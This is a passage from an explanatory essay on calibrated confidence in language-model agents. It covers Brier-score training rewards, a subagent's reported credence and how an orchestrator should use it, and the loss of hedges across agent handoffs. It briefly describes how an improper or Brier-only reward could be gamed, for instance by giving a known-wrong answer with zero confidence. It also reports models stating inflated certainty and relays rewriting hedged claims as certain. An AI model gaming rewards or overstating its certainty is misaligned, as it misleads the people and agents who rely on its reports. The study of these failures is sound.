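Another approach rewards the model for stating confidence levels that prove accurate, without using its internal signals. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

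The Brier score changes this. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so

expected loss = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report doesn't affect the second term. The first term is never negative and is 0 only when q equals p, so reporting p exactly gives the lowest expected loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

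Some rules that look sensible are not proper. If the loss were the distance between the report and the outcome, the expected loss would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). When p is above 0.5, this falls as q rises, so the best report would be 1, and training A with this loss would teach it to exaggerate.

Using the Brier score as the only reward creates a different problem. A model could give an answer it was certain was wrong, report 0 and have no loss at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the usual point for a right answer and subtract the Brier loss:

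expected reward = p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

An honest report makes the last term 0 and leaves p², which is larger for answers more likely to be right. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing its most probable answer and reporting that probability. The same method fails with the logarithmic score, which is also proper, because its penalties have no upper limit. With natural logarithms, an honest report on an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19. The model would do better to give an answer that is certain to be wrong and report a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0.

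"Honest" here means only that an agent that already had a credence would maximize its expected reward by reporting it. But training reinforces stated confidence levels that match how often similar answers are right, without checking them against the model's credence. The model might learn to produce these numbers by reading its internal state, or by associating certain questions, such as those about obscure dates, with wrong answers. Both methods would produce calibrated numbers, but only the first would report the model's own confidence.

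### What the training achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. They then tested it on those questions and on six other question sets, which covered subjects including mathematics, science and trivia. The probe in the table reads the final layer of the model that received the usual reward.

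| Method | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Usual reward, with a probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the trained task, the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also more than halved the error on other tasks, where the usual reward had made calibration worse than before training. Still, an error of 0.21 is large enough to make B deploy an upgrade that it should test. The trained model's statements outperformed the probe, especially on other tasks, so probes are not always better.

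The model also had to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to do the same lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model reached 0.09 without writing an analysis. Most of the gain therefore came from the reward, and instructing an agent to analyze its uncertainty is a poor substitute for training it with that reward.

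The model's confidences were still somewhat incoherent. When it gave several incompatible answers to one question over repeated runs, its confidences in them should have added up to no more than 1. The totals stayed close to 1 on the trained task but often exceeded 1 on other tasks.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on newer models and added a separate rating for the reasoning. Its reward discourages confidence in a right answer when the model has little confidence in the reasoning behind it, and penalizes confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other subjects. The calibration error was 0.48 with the usual reward, 0.22 with Damani and colleagues' reward and 0.17 with the RL-ARC reward.

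They also found a larger loss of accuracy. A Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 59.5 percent on mathematics with the usual reward, 52.1 percent with Damani and colleagues' reward and 56.7 percent with their own. The proof that honest reporting does not reduce accuracy applies to the best possible model under the reward, and training may produce a much worse one.

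### A failed attempt

A model can also learn to state its confidence from examples that already contain a suitable number. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B, having first published the method and the criteria for success. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7 percent of trivia answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely above guessing, while a probe at its last layer reached 0.805.

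Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times and counted the right answers. Cacioli then trained the model to state a confidence based on that count, from 5 percent for none right to 95 percent for all ten. The training used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers. After training, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 percentage points.

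The filter caused this failure by removing almost every question on which the model should have learned to express doubt. Most of the remaining questions were ones it always got right, with a target of 95 percent, so it learned to write 95.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory step outside the original plan. The AUROC rose to 0.774, although accuracy again fell by about 7.5 points. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. But the model trained on the unshuffled targets had learned to state only two confidence levels, 95 percent and 5 percent. It was right on 77.1 percent of the answers in the first group and 22.3 percent of those in the second. B would learn which group an upgrade belonged to, but if it treated "95 percent" as a 95 percent chance of being right,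 it would deploy when it should test.

Cacioli describes this as teaching the model to express its own consistency, but the targets depended on how many answers were correct, not how many matched. Ten identical wrong answers gave a target of 5 percent, even though the model had been perfectly consistent. The training therefore gave the model information about its errors that it couldn't have gotten from its repeated answers alone. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) also trains a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on graded uncertainty targets instead of scoring each stated confidence against a single right or wrong answer.

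### Frontier and reasoning models

Almost all the evidence about internal signals comes from small open models. Ferdous's had about 2 billion parameters, Cacioli's had 4 billion, and those in the steering and Brier-reward experiments had 7 or 8 billion. The largest in Kale's comparison had 32 billion. For the strongest commercial models, researchers can usually compare stated confidence only with the correct answers or with the model's own repeated answers.

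The best models state fairly accurate confidence levels on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some nearly impossible to answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Opus was slightly underconfident on every type of question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Within the GPT-5 family, raising reasoning effort from low to the standard setting improved the score from 0.141 to 0.117, but high effort brought no further gain.

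On harder tasks, calibration varies considerably between strong models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.27 for Gemini 3, although Gemini 3 was the second-best performer on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82 percent of them were right. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels and was close to calibrated in the clean version of the test, but mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

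The gap was much larger when a model forecast its success on open research problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsolved problems from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, each of which it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. They removed the unsuitable ones, leaving 87. The model gave itself an average chance of 0.617 and settled 9 (10.3 percent). Its estimates still tended to be higher for the problems it settled (AUROC 0.714). It settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

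The model probably enlarged the gap by choosing the problems that looked most solvable, since these would include many whose difficulty it had underestimated. It also gave its estimates before attempting the problems, so they don't measure how well it would judge a finished proof. Still, an orchestrator that asks subagents which tasks they can complete is asking for this kind of estimate, and it would do better to use the answers to rank the tasks than to treat them as probabilities.

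*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) compares how decisively a model words a claim with how often the model contradicts that claim when asked again. Tests against the right answers can't show whether a statement fits the model's internal state, but this measure comes closer. A model whose hedging was unrelated to its consistency would score 0.5, and the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. The measure covers confidence expressed in words rather than numbers, but the scores suggest that strong models' expressions of doubt are only weakly connected to their consistency.

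The comparison is harder for reasoning models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that measuring confidence by repeated answers doesn't carry over well to long chains of thought, where the reasoning changes along the way. It proposes a different framework and applies it to seven models on five tasks.

For some uses, a model's stated confidence has become a better signal than its token probabilities. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had models judge summaries and other texts, with a prompt warning them about overconfidence and telling them to argue both sides before deciding. In the GPT-5 generation, stated confidence agreed with human ratings more consistently than scores based on token probabilities did, especially on subjective judgments. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the prompt reduced the calibration error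 on a fact-checking task from 0.089 to 0.038. The same prompt made older models less accurate.

Developers may have few ways to measure a model's confidence. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never returned token probabilities to outside users, and Gemini models stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro. A sender built on one of these models can state its confidence as a number or answer the question several times, but its developer can't check either against the model's hidden states.

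## How should the receiver change its own credence?

Agent B can learn from agent A's stated confidence without knowing how A works internally. B can treat the report like a test result and multiply its own odds by the report's likelihood ratio.

### Using a track record

Suppose B has a credence of 0.7 that the upgrade is compatible before A reports "95". In the past, A has given "95" to 60 percent of the claims that turned out to be true and 20 percent of those that turned out to be false. The likelihood ratio is 3, so B's odds rise from 2.33 to 7 and its credence rises to 0.875. That is still below B's threshold of 0.9, so B should test the upgrade. If B had taken "95" at face value, it would have deployed it.

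Another sender might report "95" for 90 percent of true claims and 85 percent of false ones. The same report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, and B's credence rises to about 0.71. If a sender reported "95" for a larger share of false claims than of true ones, it would be what Easwaran and colleagues call an anti-expert, and a "95" from it should make B less confident.

This calculation does not use A's real credence. Even if B knew that A's credence was 0.95, it would still need to know how often A is that confident about true claims and about false ones. B could learn just as much from a sender with no credences if its reports had the same track record. An internal signal, such as a probe's score, would help B only if it separated true claims from false ones better than A's statements do.

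A track record also lets B correct numbers that are consistently wrong. Suppose A is right 80 percent of the time when it reports "95" and 60 percent of the time when it reports "85". B can then read "95" as 80 percent and "85" as 60 percent, which is called recalibration. This works however far off the numbers are, as long as claims with different chances of being right get different numbers. If A reports "95" for both kinds of claim, B sees only a combined accuracy somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and no correction to the number can separate the two groups.

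If B has evidence of its own, the recalibrated figure isn't yet its new credence. At the rates in the first example, if 50 of 100 upgrades were compatible, A would report "95" for 30 compatible upgrades and 10 incompatible ones, and 75 percent of those reports would be right. If 80 of the 100 were compatible, A would report "95" for 48 compatible upgrades and 4 incompatible ones, and 92 percent would be right. The likelihood ratio is 3 in both cases, and the second percentage is higher only because more of the upgrades were compatible. To find the likelihood ratio from the second record, B divides the odds that a "95" report was right (48 to 4, or 12) by the odds that any upgrade in the record was compatible (80 to 20, or 4).

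B also needs a long record. If it has seen only 50 incompatible upgrades and A reported "95" for 10 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 percent. Even if the 60 percent figure is exact, B's new credence could reasonably be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.93, a range that includes B's threshold. Since a model's confidence ratings shift with the prompt, a record from one prompt or model version may not apply to another.

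As Easwaran et al. point out, people rarely have the likelihoods that this method needs, and the number needed grows quickly. If two colleagues each spread their credence over four possibilities, in steps of 0.1, a person would need opinions about more than 300,000 combinations. An orchestrator that has sent A thousands of similar yes-or-no questions is in a much better position. For a new kind of task or a new subagent, it will need a simpler rule.

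### Adopting the sender's number, or averaging

The simplest rule is for the receiver, B, to adopt the credence of the sender, A. This is correct if A knows everything relevant that B knows and has since learned more. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who share their information and agree on a credence. One then collects more evidence while the other learns nothing new. An orchestrator is in much the same position as the second person if it tells a subagent everything it knows and then waits.

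Deference becomes harder when there are two senders. Suppose the orchestrator has a credence of 0.7 and sends out two subagents, which gather separate evidence and both report 0.8. Each has found evidence for the upgrade that the other hasn't, so the orchestrator should move to about 0.87, a number that neither subagent reported.

Averaging gives

new credence = (p + q) / 2

or a weighted version that counts one agent's opinion more than the other's. It's easy to calculate, and B needs to know nothing about how A reached its number. According to Dietrich (2010), in *Bayesian Group Belief*, averaging suits people who have the same information and disagree only about how to interpret it.

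When agents have different information, their agreement is evidence, but averaging gives it no weight. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 0.97 confident of a drug dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently reaches 0.96 for the same dosage. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence to 0.965, even though the colleague agrees.

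The result of averaging can also depend on the order opinions arrive in. An agent at 0.3 that averages first with a colleague at 0.5 and then with one at 0.8 ends at 0.6. If it hears from them in the opposite order, it ends at 0.525. An orchestrator that averages in each report as it comes in would reach different conclusions depending on which subagent finished first. It can avoid this by waiting for all the reports and averaging them together, but it would still be ignoring the evidence behind them.

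B also faces a problem if it would defer to either of two experts alone and plans to average their credences when they differ. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) describes a proof by Dawid and colleagues that this plan is coherent only if B is certain that the experts will never differ. The plan implies that, whatever either expert reports, B expects the other to report the same number on average. This is possible only if B is certain that the two reports will be equal.

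Eder argues in *Disagreement in a Group* that such problems arise because averaging uses only the credences. She is concerned with compromises that a group can act on even if its members don't adopt them as their own opinions. She proposes that the members combine their evidence and, separately, their ways of judging what evidence supports. That would require much more communication than sending a number.

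### Multiplying the odds

Upco, the rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose, needs only the two credences. B multiplies its own odds by A's odds, so that

new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Jäger and Shackel's formula for testimony, q / (q + b − qb), becomes this one when we replace b with (1 − p)/p and multiply the top and bottom by p.

With Upco, the doctor at 0.97 who hears 0.96 moves to 0.999. Easwaran and colleagues call it synergy when the result is higher or lower than every credence that went into it. They consider it reasonable here because two doctors working independently are much less likely to both make the same mistake than one doctor is to make it. The order of the reports doesn't affect the result, so the agents at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 reach 0.63 in any order.

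Upco is a shortcut for Bayes' rule that gives the same answer when the likelihood ratio of a report of q is q/(1 − q). For example, a report of 0.9 must be nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. B would find this ratio in the record of a perfectly calibrated sender if half of the sender's claims were true. If B uses Upco, it therefore assumes that A's numbers are well calibrated, which many models' numbers are not, and that a report of 0.5 is not evidence for or against the claim.

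The second assumption causes trouble when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose one of ten files is faulty, B gives each a credence of 0.1, and A reports 0.5 for the third file. The formula above leaves B at 0.1, as if A had told it nothing. B should instead multiply the two agents' credences for each file and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.5 for the third file. But B can do this only if A reports its credence for all ten files.

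Upco can also raise a credence higher than is reasonable. In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two times in three. Both have a credence of 0.6 that the next toss will land heads. Upco combines these into 0.69, which is higher than the chance of heads for either kind of coin. Their evidence is about which kind of coin it is, so they should combine their credences about that instead. Each has a credence of 0.6 that the coin is biased. Upco raises this to 0.69, which gives a credence of only 0.62 in heads.

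### Dividing out the sender's prior

Pettigrew and Weisberg use the evidence behind the credences to explain why multiplication works. In their main example, two friends want to know a coin's bias, and both start out treating every possible bias as equally plausible. Each tosses the coin 20 times in private. One gets 5 heads and the other gets 15.

If x is the coin's chance of landing heads, the first friend's credence is now spread over the values of x in proportion to x⁵(1 − x)¹⁵, and the second friend's in proportion to x¹⁵(1 − x)⁵. Averaging the two gives a curve with humps near 1/4 and 3/4, even though 20 of the 40 tosses landed heads, which suggests a fair coin. Multiplying them gives a credence proportional to x²⁰(1 − x)²⁰, which has a single peak at 1/2. Either friend would have this same credence after seeing all 40 tosses. Multiplying combines the friends' evidence without their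 having to describe any tosses, and it works just as well if one has tossed the coin more often than the other.

The result depends on three conditions. The first is independence: once the coin's bias is known, one friend's tosses reveal nothing more about the other's. The friends must also agree on how probable each result is for each possible bias. Finally, the friend whose opinion is being added must have started with even credences. If not, B has to remove that starting point, because A's present odds are its prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of its evidence. Dividing by the prior leaves the evidence:

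B's new odds = B's odds × (A's present odds / A's prior odds)

Dietrich proves a general version of this formula for groups. If the members' evidence is independent given each hypothesis, the group can take account of it using only their credences before and after they saw it. They don't have to describe the evidence, which may be too complex to put into words. Their present credences alone are not enough. If two people who started with the same prior are both at 0.75, their combined credence should be 0.988 if the prior was 0.1, 0.9 if it was 0.5, and 0.75 if it was 0.75. If the prior was 0.9, both have found evidence against the claim, and their combined credence should be 0.5.

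In the upgrade example, A's credence is 0.8 and B's is 0.7. The table shows how B's decision depends on the rule it uses and, in the last three rows, on the prior both agents shared before gathering separate evidence.

| How B uses A's 0.8 | B's new credence | B's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two credences | 0.75 | Test |
| Adopt A's credence | 0.80 | Test |
| Multiply the odds and divide out a prior of 0.6 | 0.862 | Test |
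| Multiply the odds, with an even prior | 0.903 | Deploy |
| Multiply the odds and divide out a prior of 0.3 | 0.956 | Deploy |

B should deploy only if the prior was below about 0.51. If the prior was 0.6 and B uses plain Upco, it will deploy at an expected loss of 1.4 when it could have tested at a loss of 1. If the prior was 0.3 and B averages, it will test at a loss of 1 when deploying would have had an expected loss of only 0.4.

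It isn't obvious what a language model's prior is, since it has no credences from before it read anything. A developer could ask A for a credence before it runs any checks, or use the share of similar upgrades that proved compatible. The second option also works for an agent that knows 80 percent of a vendor's upgrades are compatible, runs no tests and always reports 0.8. Dividing the agent's odds of 4 by the base-rate odds of 4 gives a likelihood ratio of 1, so B rightly learns nothing from the report.

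If B doesn't know A's prior and multiplies anyway, it treats that prior as evidence too. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this is sometimes reasonable, because A's prior may reflect an insight that B lacks. They compare having such a prior to having seen one extra toss of the coin. The comparison is unconvincing when A and B are copies of the same model, since both probably started with the same prior.

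The independence condition can also fail in a way that favors averaging. Suppose two friends have each seen 15 heads in 20 separate tosses of a coin and report only their credence that the next toss will land heads. If they began by treating every bias as equally plausible, each reports 16/22, or 0.73. Their combined evidence, 30 heads in 40 tosses, supports a credence of 31/42, or 0.74. Averaging gives 0.73, which is nearly right. Upco gives 0.88, because it treats the result of the next toss as a settled fact that both friends have investigated, although they have learned only about the coin's bias. An agent's credence that an upgrade will work on the next server may be similar, if some servers fail at random.

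### Counting shared evidence once

Suppose A and B both start at 0.5 and read the same web page, which supports the upgrade with a likelihood ratio of 4. Both are now at 0.8. If B multiplies its odds by A's, it reaches 0.94 and deploys. But the two agents still have only one page of evidence between them, so B should have stayed at 0.8, where deploying has an expected loss of 2. With five agents that have all read the page, Upco gives 0.999.

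B corrects for this by dividing out whatever it shares with A, just as it divides out a shared prior. Suppose A has also run a test with a likelihood ratio of 2, and B has read a customer's report with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Their odds are 8 and 6, which multiply to 48, a credence of 0.98. Dividing by 4 for the page they both read gives odds of 12 and a credence of 0.92. B can make this correction only if it knows that A read the page and how much the page should count.

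With more than two agents, some of them may share evidence that the others lack. Dietrich shows how to combine credences in this case, but each subgroup that shares evidence has to work out what its credence would be on that evidence alone. Ten agents could need up to 1,023 such credences. It is usually easier for the agents to show everyone the shared evidence first, so that it becomes part of a common starting point.

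Agents can also create an overlap by talking to each other. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people at 0.6 share their credences and both move to 0.69. If someone at 0.8 then multiplies their own odds by the odds of both new credences, they reach 0.95, whereas the original credences would have taken them only to 0.90. Each new credence already contains both opinions, so each opinion counts twice. Here, halving each report's weight by taking the square root of its odds restores 0.90. In more complicated cases the right weights are unclear, and Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple rule can handle partly dependent opinions.

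Two copies of one model may make the same mistakes even when they have read different pages, because they learned from the same data. B needs to know how much the second copy's report adds to the first. Suppose each copy approves 80 percent of compatible upgrades and 20 percent of incompatible ones. Suppose also that when the first copy approves an upgrade, the second approves it 95 percent of the time if it is compatible and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. The second approval then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so two approvals should move B from 0.5 to 0.81. If B treated the copies as independent, it would move to 0.94. A developer can measure these approval rates by running both copies on past cases with known outcomes.

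A second opinion on the same evidence can still help if the main risk is a random slip. When two friends separately calculate their shares of the same restaurant bill, each could make an arithmetic mistake whether or not the other does. Easwaran and colleagues therefore think it's safe to multiply their credences as if their evidence were separate. Running a model twice on the same calculation could likewise help, but only with errors that vary from run to run. If the model misunderstands the file format, it will probably do so both times.

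Judgments about what inconclusive evidence shows fall in between. Suppose two forecasters study the same weather data, which supports a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. Each is 75 percent confident that it supports 0.6, so each gives rain 0.55. Their agreement should raise that confidence to 90 percent, and so raise their credence in rain to 0.58. Their credence in rain should never rise above 0.6, however many forecasters agree, because the data can't support more than that.

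### What agents can achieve by exchanging credences

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents who share a prior and follow Bayes' rule must have equal credences in a claim if those credences are common knowledge. This holds even if the agents have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means both agents know the two credences, both know the other knows them, and so on.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that A's credence in a claim is 0.8 and B's is 0.7. A's credence is 0.8 in every situation that is possible given what is common knowledge, so the claim's average probability across those situations, using the shared prior, must be 0.8. By the same reasoning for B, that average must also be 0.7. One average can't have two values, so the credences can't differ.

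Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how agents reach agreement. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that they can do it by taking turns to announce their credences and updating on each announcement. If they could have observed only finitely many things, they will agree after finitely many rounds. For example, suppose A and B both started at 0.5, and independent evidence then moved A to 0.8 and B to 0.7. Each knows that the other started at 0.5 and has independent evidence. When A announces 0.8, B works out that A's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4 and moves to 0.903. When B announces this new credence, A can work out the strength of B's evidence and also moves to 0.903, which is higher than either agent's credence before the announcements.

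Language models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Two copies of a model may start with nearly the same prior, but models don't always update by Bayes' rule, and neither copy can be sure that the other does. Their agreement is also weak evidence that they have combined what they know. Two agents that always average their credences will agree at 0.75 after one exchange, whatever evidence those credences were based on.

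Even ideal agents can agree without combining their evidence. Suppose an upgrade works only if two settings match, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. A sees that the first is on, and B sees that the second is off. Seeing one setting doesn't change the probability that the two match, so both agents announce 0.5. They would have announced 0.5 whatever they had seen, so neither learns anything from the other, and repeating the exchange won't help. If A had sent its setting instead of its credence, B would have known that the upgrade would fail.

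## What happens to uncertainty when results are handed over in text?

The updating rules all assume that B receives A's credence, or at least a report of it. In experiments on handoffs, much of the sender's uncertainty never reaches the receiver. Sometimes the sender leaves it out, and sometimes it is lost when another agent rewrites the message on the way.

### Certain of the message, ignorant of the claim

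*Lost in Communication* (2026) compares a subagent's uncertainty when it answers a question with an orchestrator's uncertainty when it relays the reply. The study applies four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks that involve recalling facts, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainties correlate only weakly, even when the relayed content stays the same. The study calls this loss "vanishing uncertainty".

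Semantic entropy can show how a handover in text hides uncertainty. Suppose A answers "compatible" in eight of ten runs and "incompatible" in the other two, for a semantic entropy of 0.72 bits. It then sends the orchestrator one message, "The upgrade is compatible". If the orchestrator reports A's finding ten times, it will probably write "compatible" every time, with a semantic entropy of 0 and token probabilities close to 1. These figures correctly measure how sure the orchestrator is of what to write, given A's message, but they would be the same if A had answered "compatible" in all ten runs. A developer who monitors only the orchestrator will see a confident system in both cases.

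The software that runs the agents can track the uncertainty separately. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) describes a method that records which earlier outputs each agent used. During a single run, it uses the uncertainty of those outputs to help calculate how likely each new output is to be wrong. If A's answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong and the orchestrator copies it perfectly, the orchestrator's answer should have the same chance of being wrong.

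### Many states, one message

Shi and colleagues give a general reason why the orchestrator can't recover A's doubt from a plain message. Suppose an agent is choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, which is almost the maximum for three options. If the agent always sends its first choice, the search tool gets the same query both times. A receiver that estimates uncertainty from the query alone must therefore reach the same estimate in both cases, however good its method.

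This argument applies to messages that contain only the sender's choice. If the agent adds "0.95" or "0.36", the two messages differ, although both are still text. But a number can leave out what the doubt is about. In another of their examples, an agent must find out where the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the agent may pass on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A low score would make the receiver cautious but wouldn't reveal the second composer.

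To compare different kinds of message, Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B, a small model, use web search to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. They sampled 20 answers to each question and labeled its uncertainty high or low depending on how much the answers varied in meaning. A second component then tried to predict the label from what the first agent passed on. The AUROC in the table measures how well it separated the two groups of questions.

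| What the receiver gets | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The description helped more than the score, and the hidden state helped most, but the accuracies are less impressive than they look. Shi and colleagues report that 79 percent of a set of 600 questions were high in uncertainty under the strict definition. If the test questions had the same mix, a receiver could match the text description's accuracy by always predicting "high".

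The labels also come from the model's own answers, so they show whether A would have answered consistently, not whether it was right. A could have worked out the label from its 20 answers and sent it as a single word, which would have given an AUROC of 1. The score's low result therefore shows that this particular score was poor, not that a number can't convey the uncertainty.

The experiment used only one small model and one set of questions, so we can't tell from it how much better hidden states are in general. There is broader evidence that B benefits from some signal of the sender's uncertainty. Shi and colleagues also compared receivers with and without such a signal, and having one reduced overconfidence in every model they tested.

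### How errors change form

A chain of agents can also remove the details that would have made a receiver suspicious. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent copied figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency without seeing the filings. After the first stage, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures, changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

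In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3 percent increase. The writer then describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply-chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the report because it is consistent.

Singh and Pawar tested how easy the errors were to find after each stage. They asked GPT-4o, which could not see the filings, to flag suspicious claims, and they used a simple program to compare the figures in the text with the correct ones.

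| Output of | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The largest drop came at the first handoff, where copied figures became calculations. In the final reports, 23.7 percent of the errors were missed by both methods.

In a second experiment, Singh and Pawar put an automatic check at each of the three handoffs. The checks missed 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent of the errors. Singh and Pawar call these escape rates and conclude that an error is almost impossible to catch once it is part of a narrative. The last figure probably overstates the difficulty. The widths of the confidence intervals suggest that each rate covers all 346 errors, including those the agents had already removed after an earlier check. Only about a quarter of the altered figures were still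 in the text when the third check ran. If so, the three checks caught roughly 78, 74 and 43 percent of the errors still present when each ran.

With all three checks, 16.2 percent of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 60.7 percent without checks and 58.4 percent with a single check at the end. But the check at the end could only flag errors, because no agent came after it to correct them. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence that late checks can't find errors, and the falling detection rates are better evidence of this.

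Singh and Pawar changed the figures after the researcher had written them, so these errors weren't doubts that an agent failed to pass on. They matter for credences because they show what B loses when it gets a conclusion without the details behind it. If B receives "significant cost headwinds" instead of "$71.2 billion", it has no figure to look up in the filing.

### How hedges disappear

When a sender does write down its doubt, the next model to rewrite the message often changes how certain it sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for what the scan showed, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase gave it as the explanation.

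GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but its judgments matched the consensus of 129 people better than the average person's did. By this measure, the five main models changed the certainty of 38 to 64 percent of the scientific sentences they paraphrased and 24 to 38 percent of the radiology sentences. When they rewrote scientific findings as newspaper reports, the figure reached 75 percent. Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

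Larger models also changed the certainty of many sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55.7 percent of its news versions and GPT-5.4 in 46.1 percent. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Instructions to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but the certainty of roughly 40 percent of the sentences still changed. This removes the average bias, but B still can't tell whether the relay has raised or lowered the certainty of any single message.

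The changes can build up over several handoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20 percent of the radiology sentences more certain than the originals after one paraphrase, and 40 percent after five. With scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that a lower temperature limits how much content is distorted in chains of translations. But Belem and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 distorted certainty more, mostly toward greater certainty.

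In the upgrade example, suppose A writes "probably compatible" when its credence is 0.8 and "compatible" when it is 0.99, and each credence occurs half the time. If the words arrive unchanged, B can tell the two kinds of upgrade apart, and its average expected cost is 0.55. If a relay drops "probably" one time in five, B deploys some upgrades that it should have tested, and the cost rises to 0.65. It rises to 0.75 if the relay drops the word two times in five.

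Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used much longer chains. They passed a text through 100 separate calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, each instructed to share the important parts with the next agent, and repeated this 100 times. One text was a news article about a plan to renovate public libraries, in which they tracked 26 details. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but the hedges, such as a warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. That figure is rough because the article contained only two hedges.

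Another experiment started with ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores were between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale. After 100 steps, all the scores were close to 4.4, and 98.5 percent of the variance between them had disappeared. The final texts weren't especially overconfident, but a reader could learn almost nothing from their wording about how certain the original had been.

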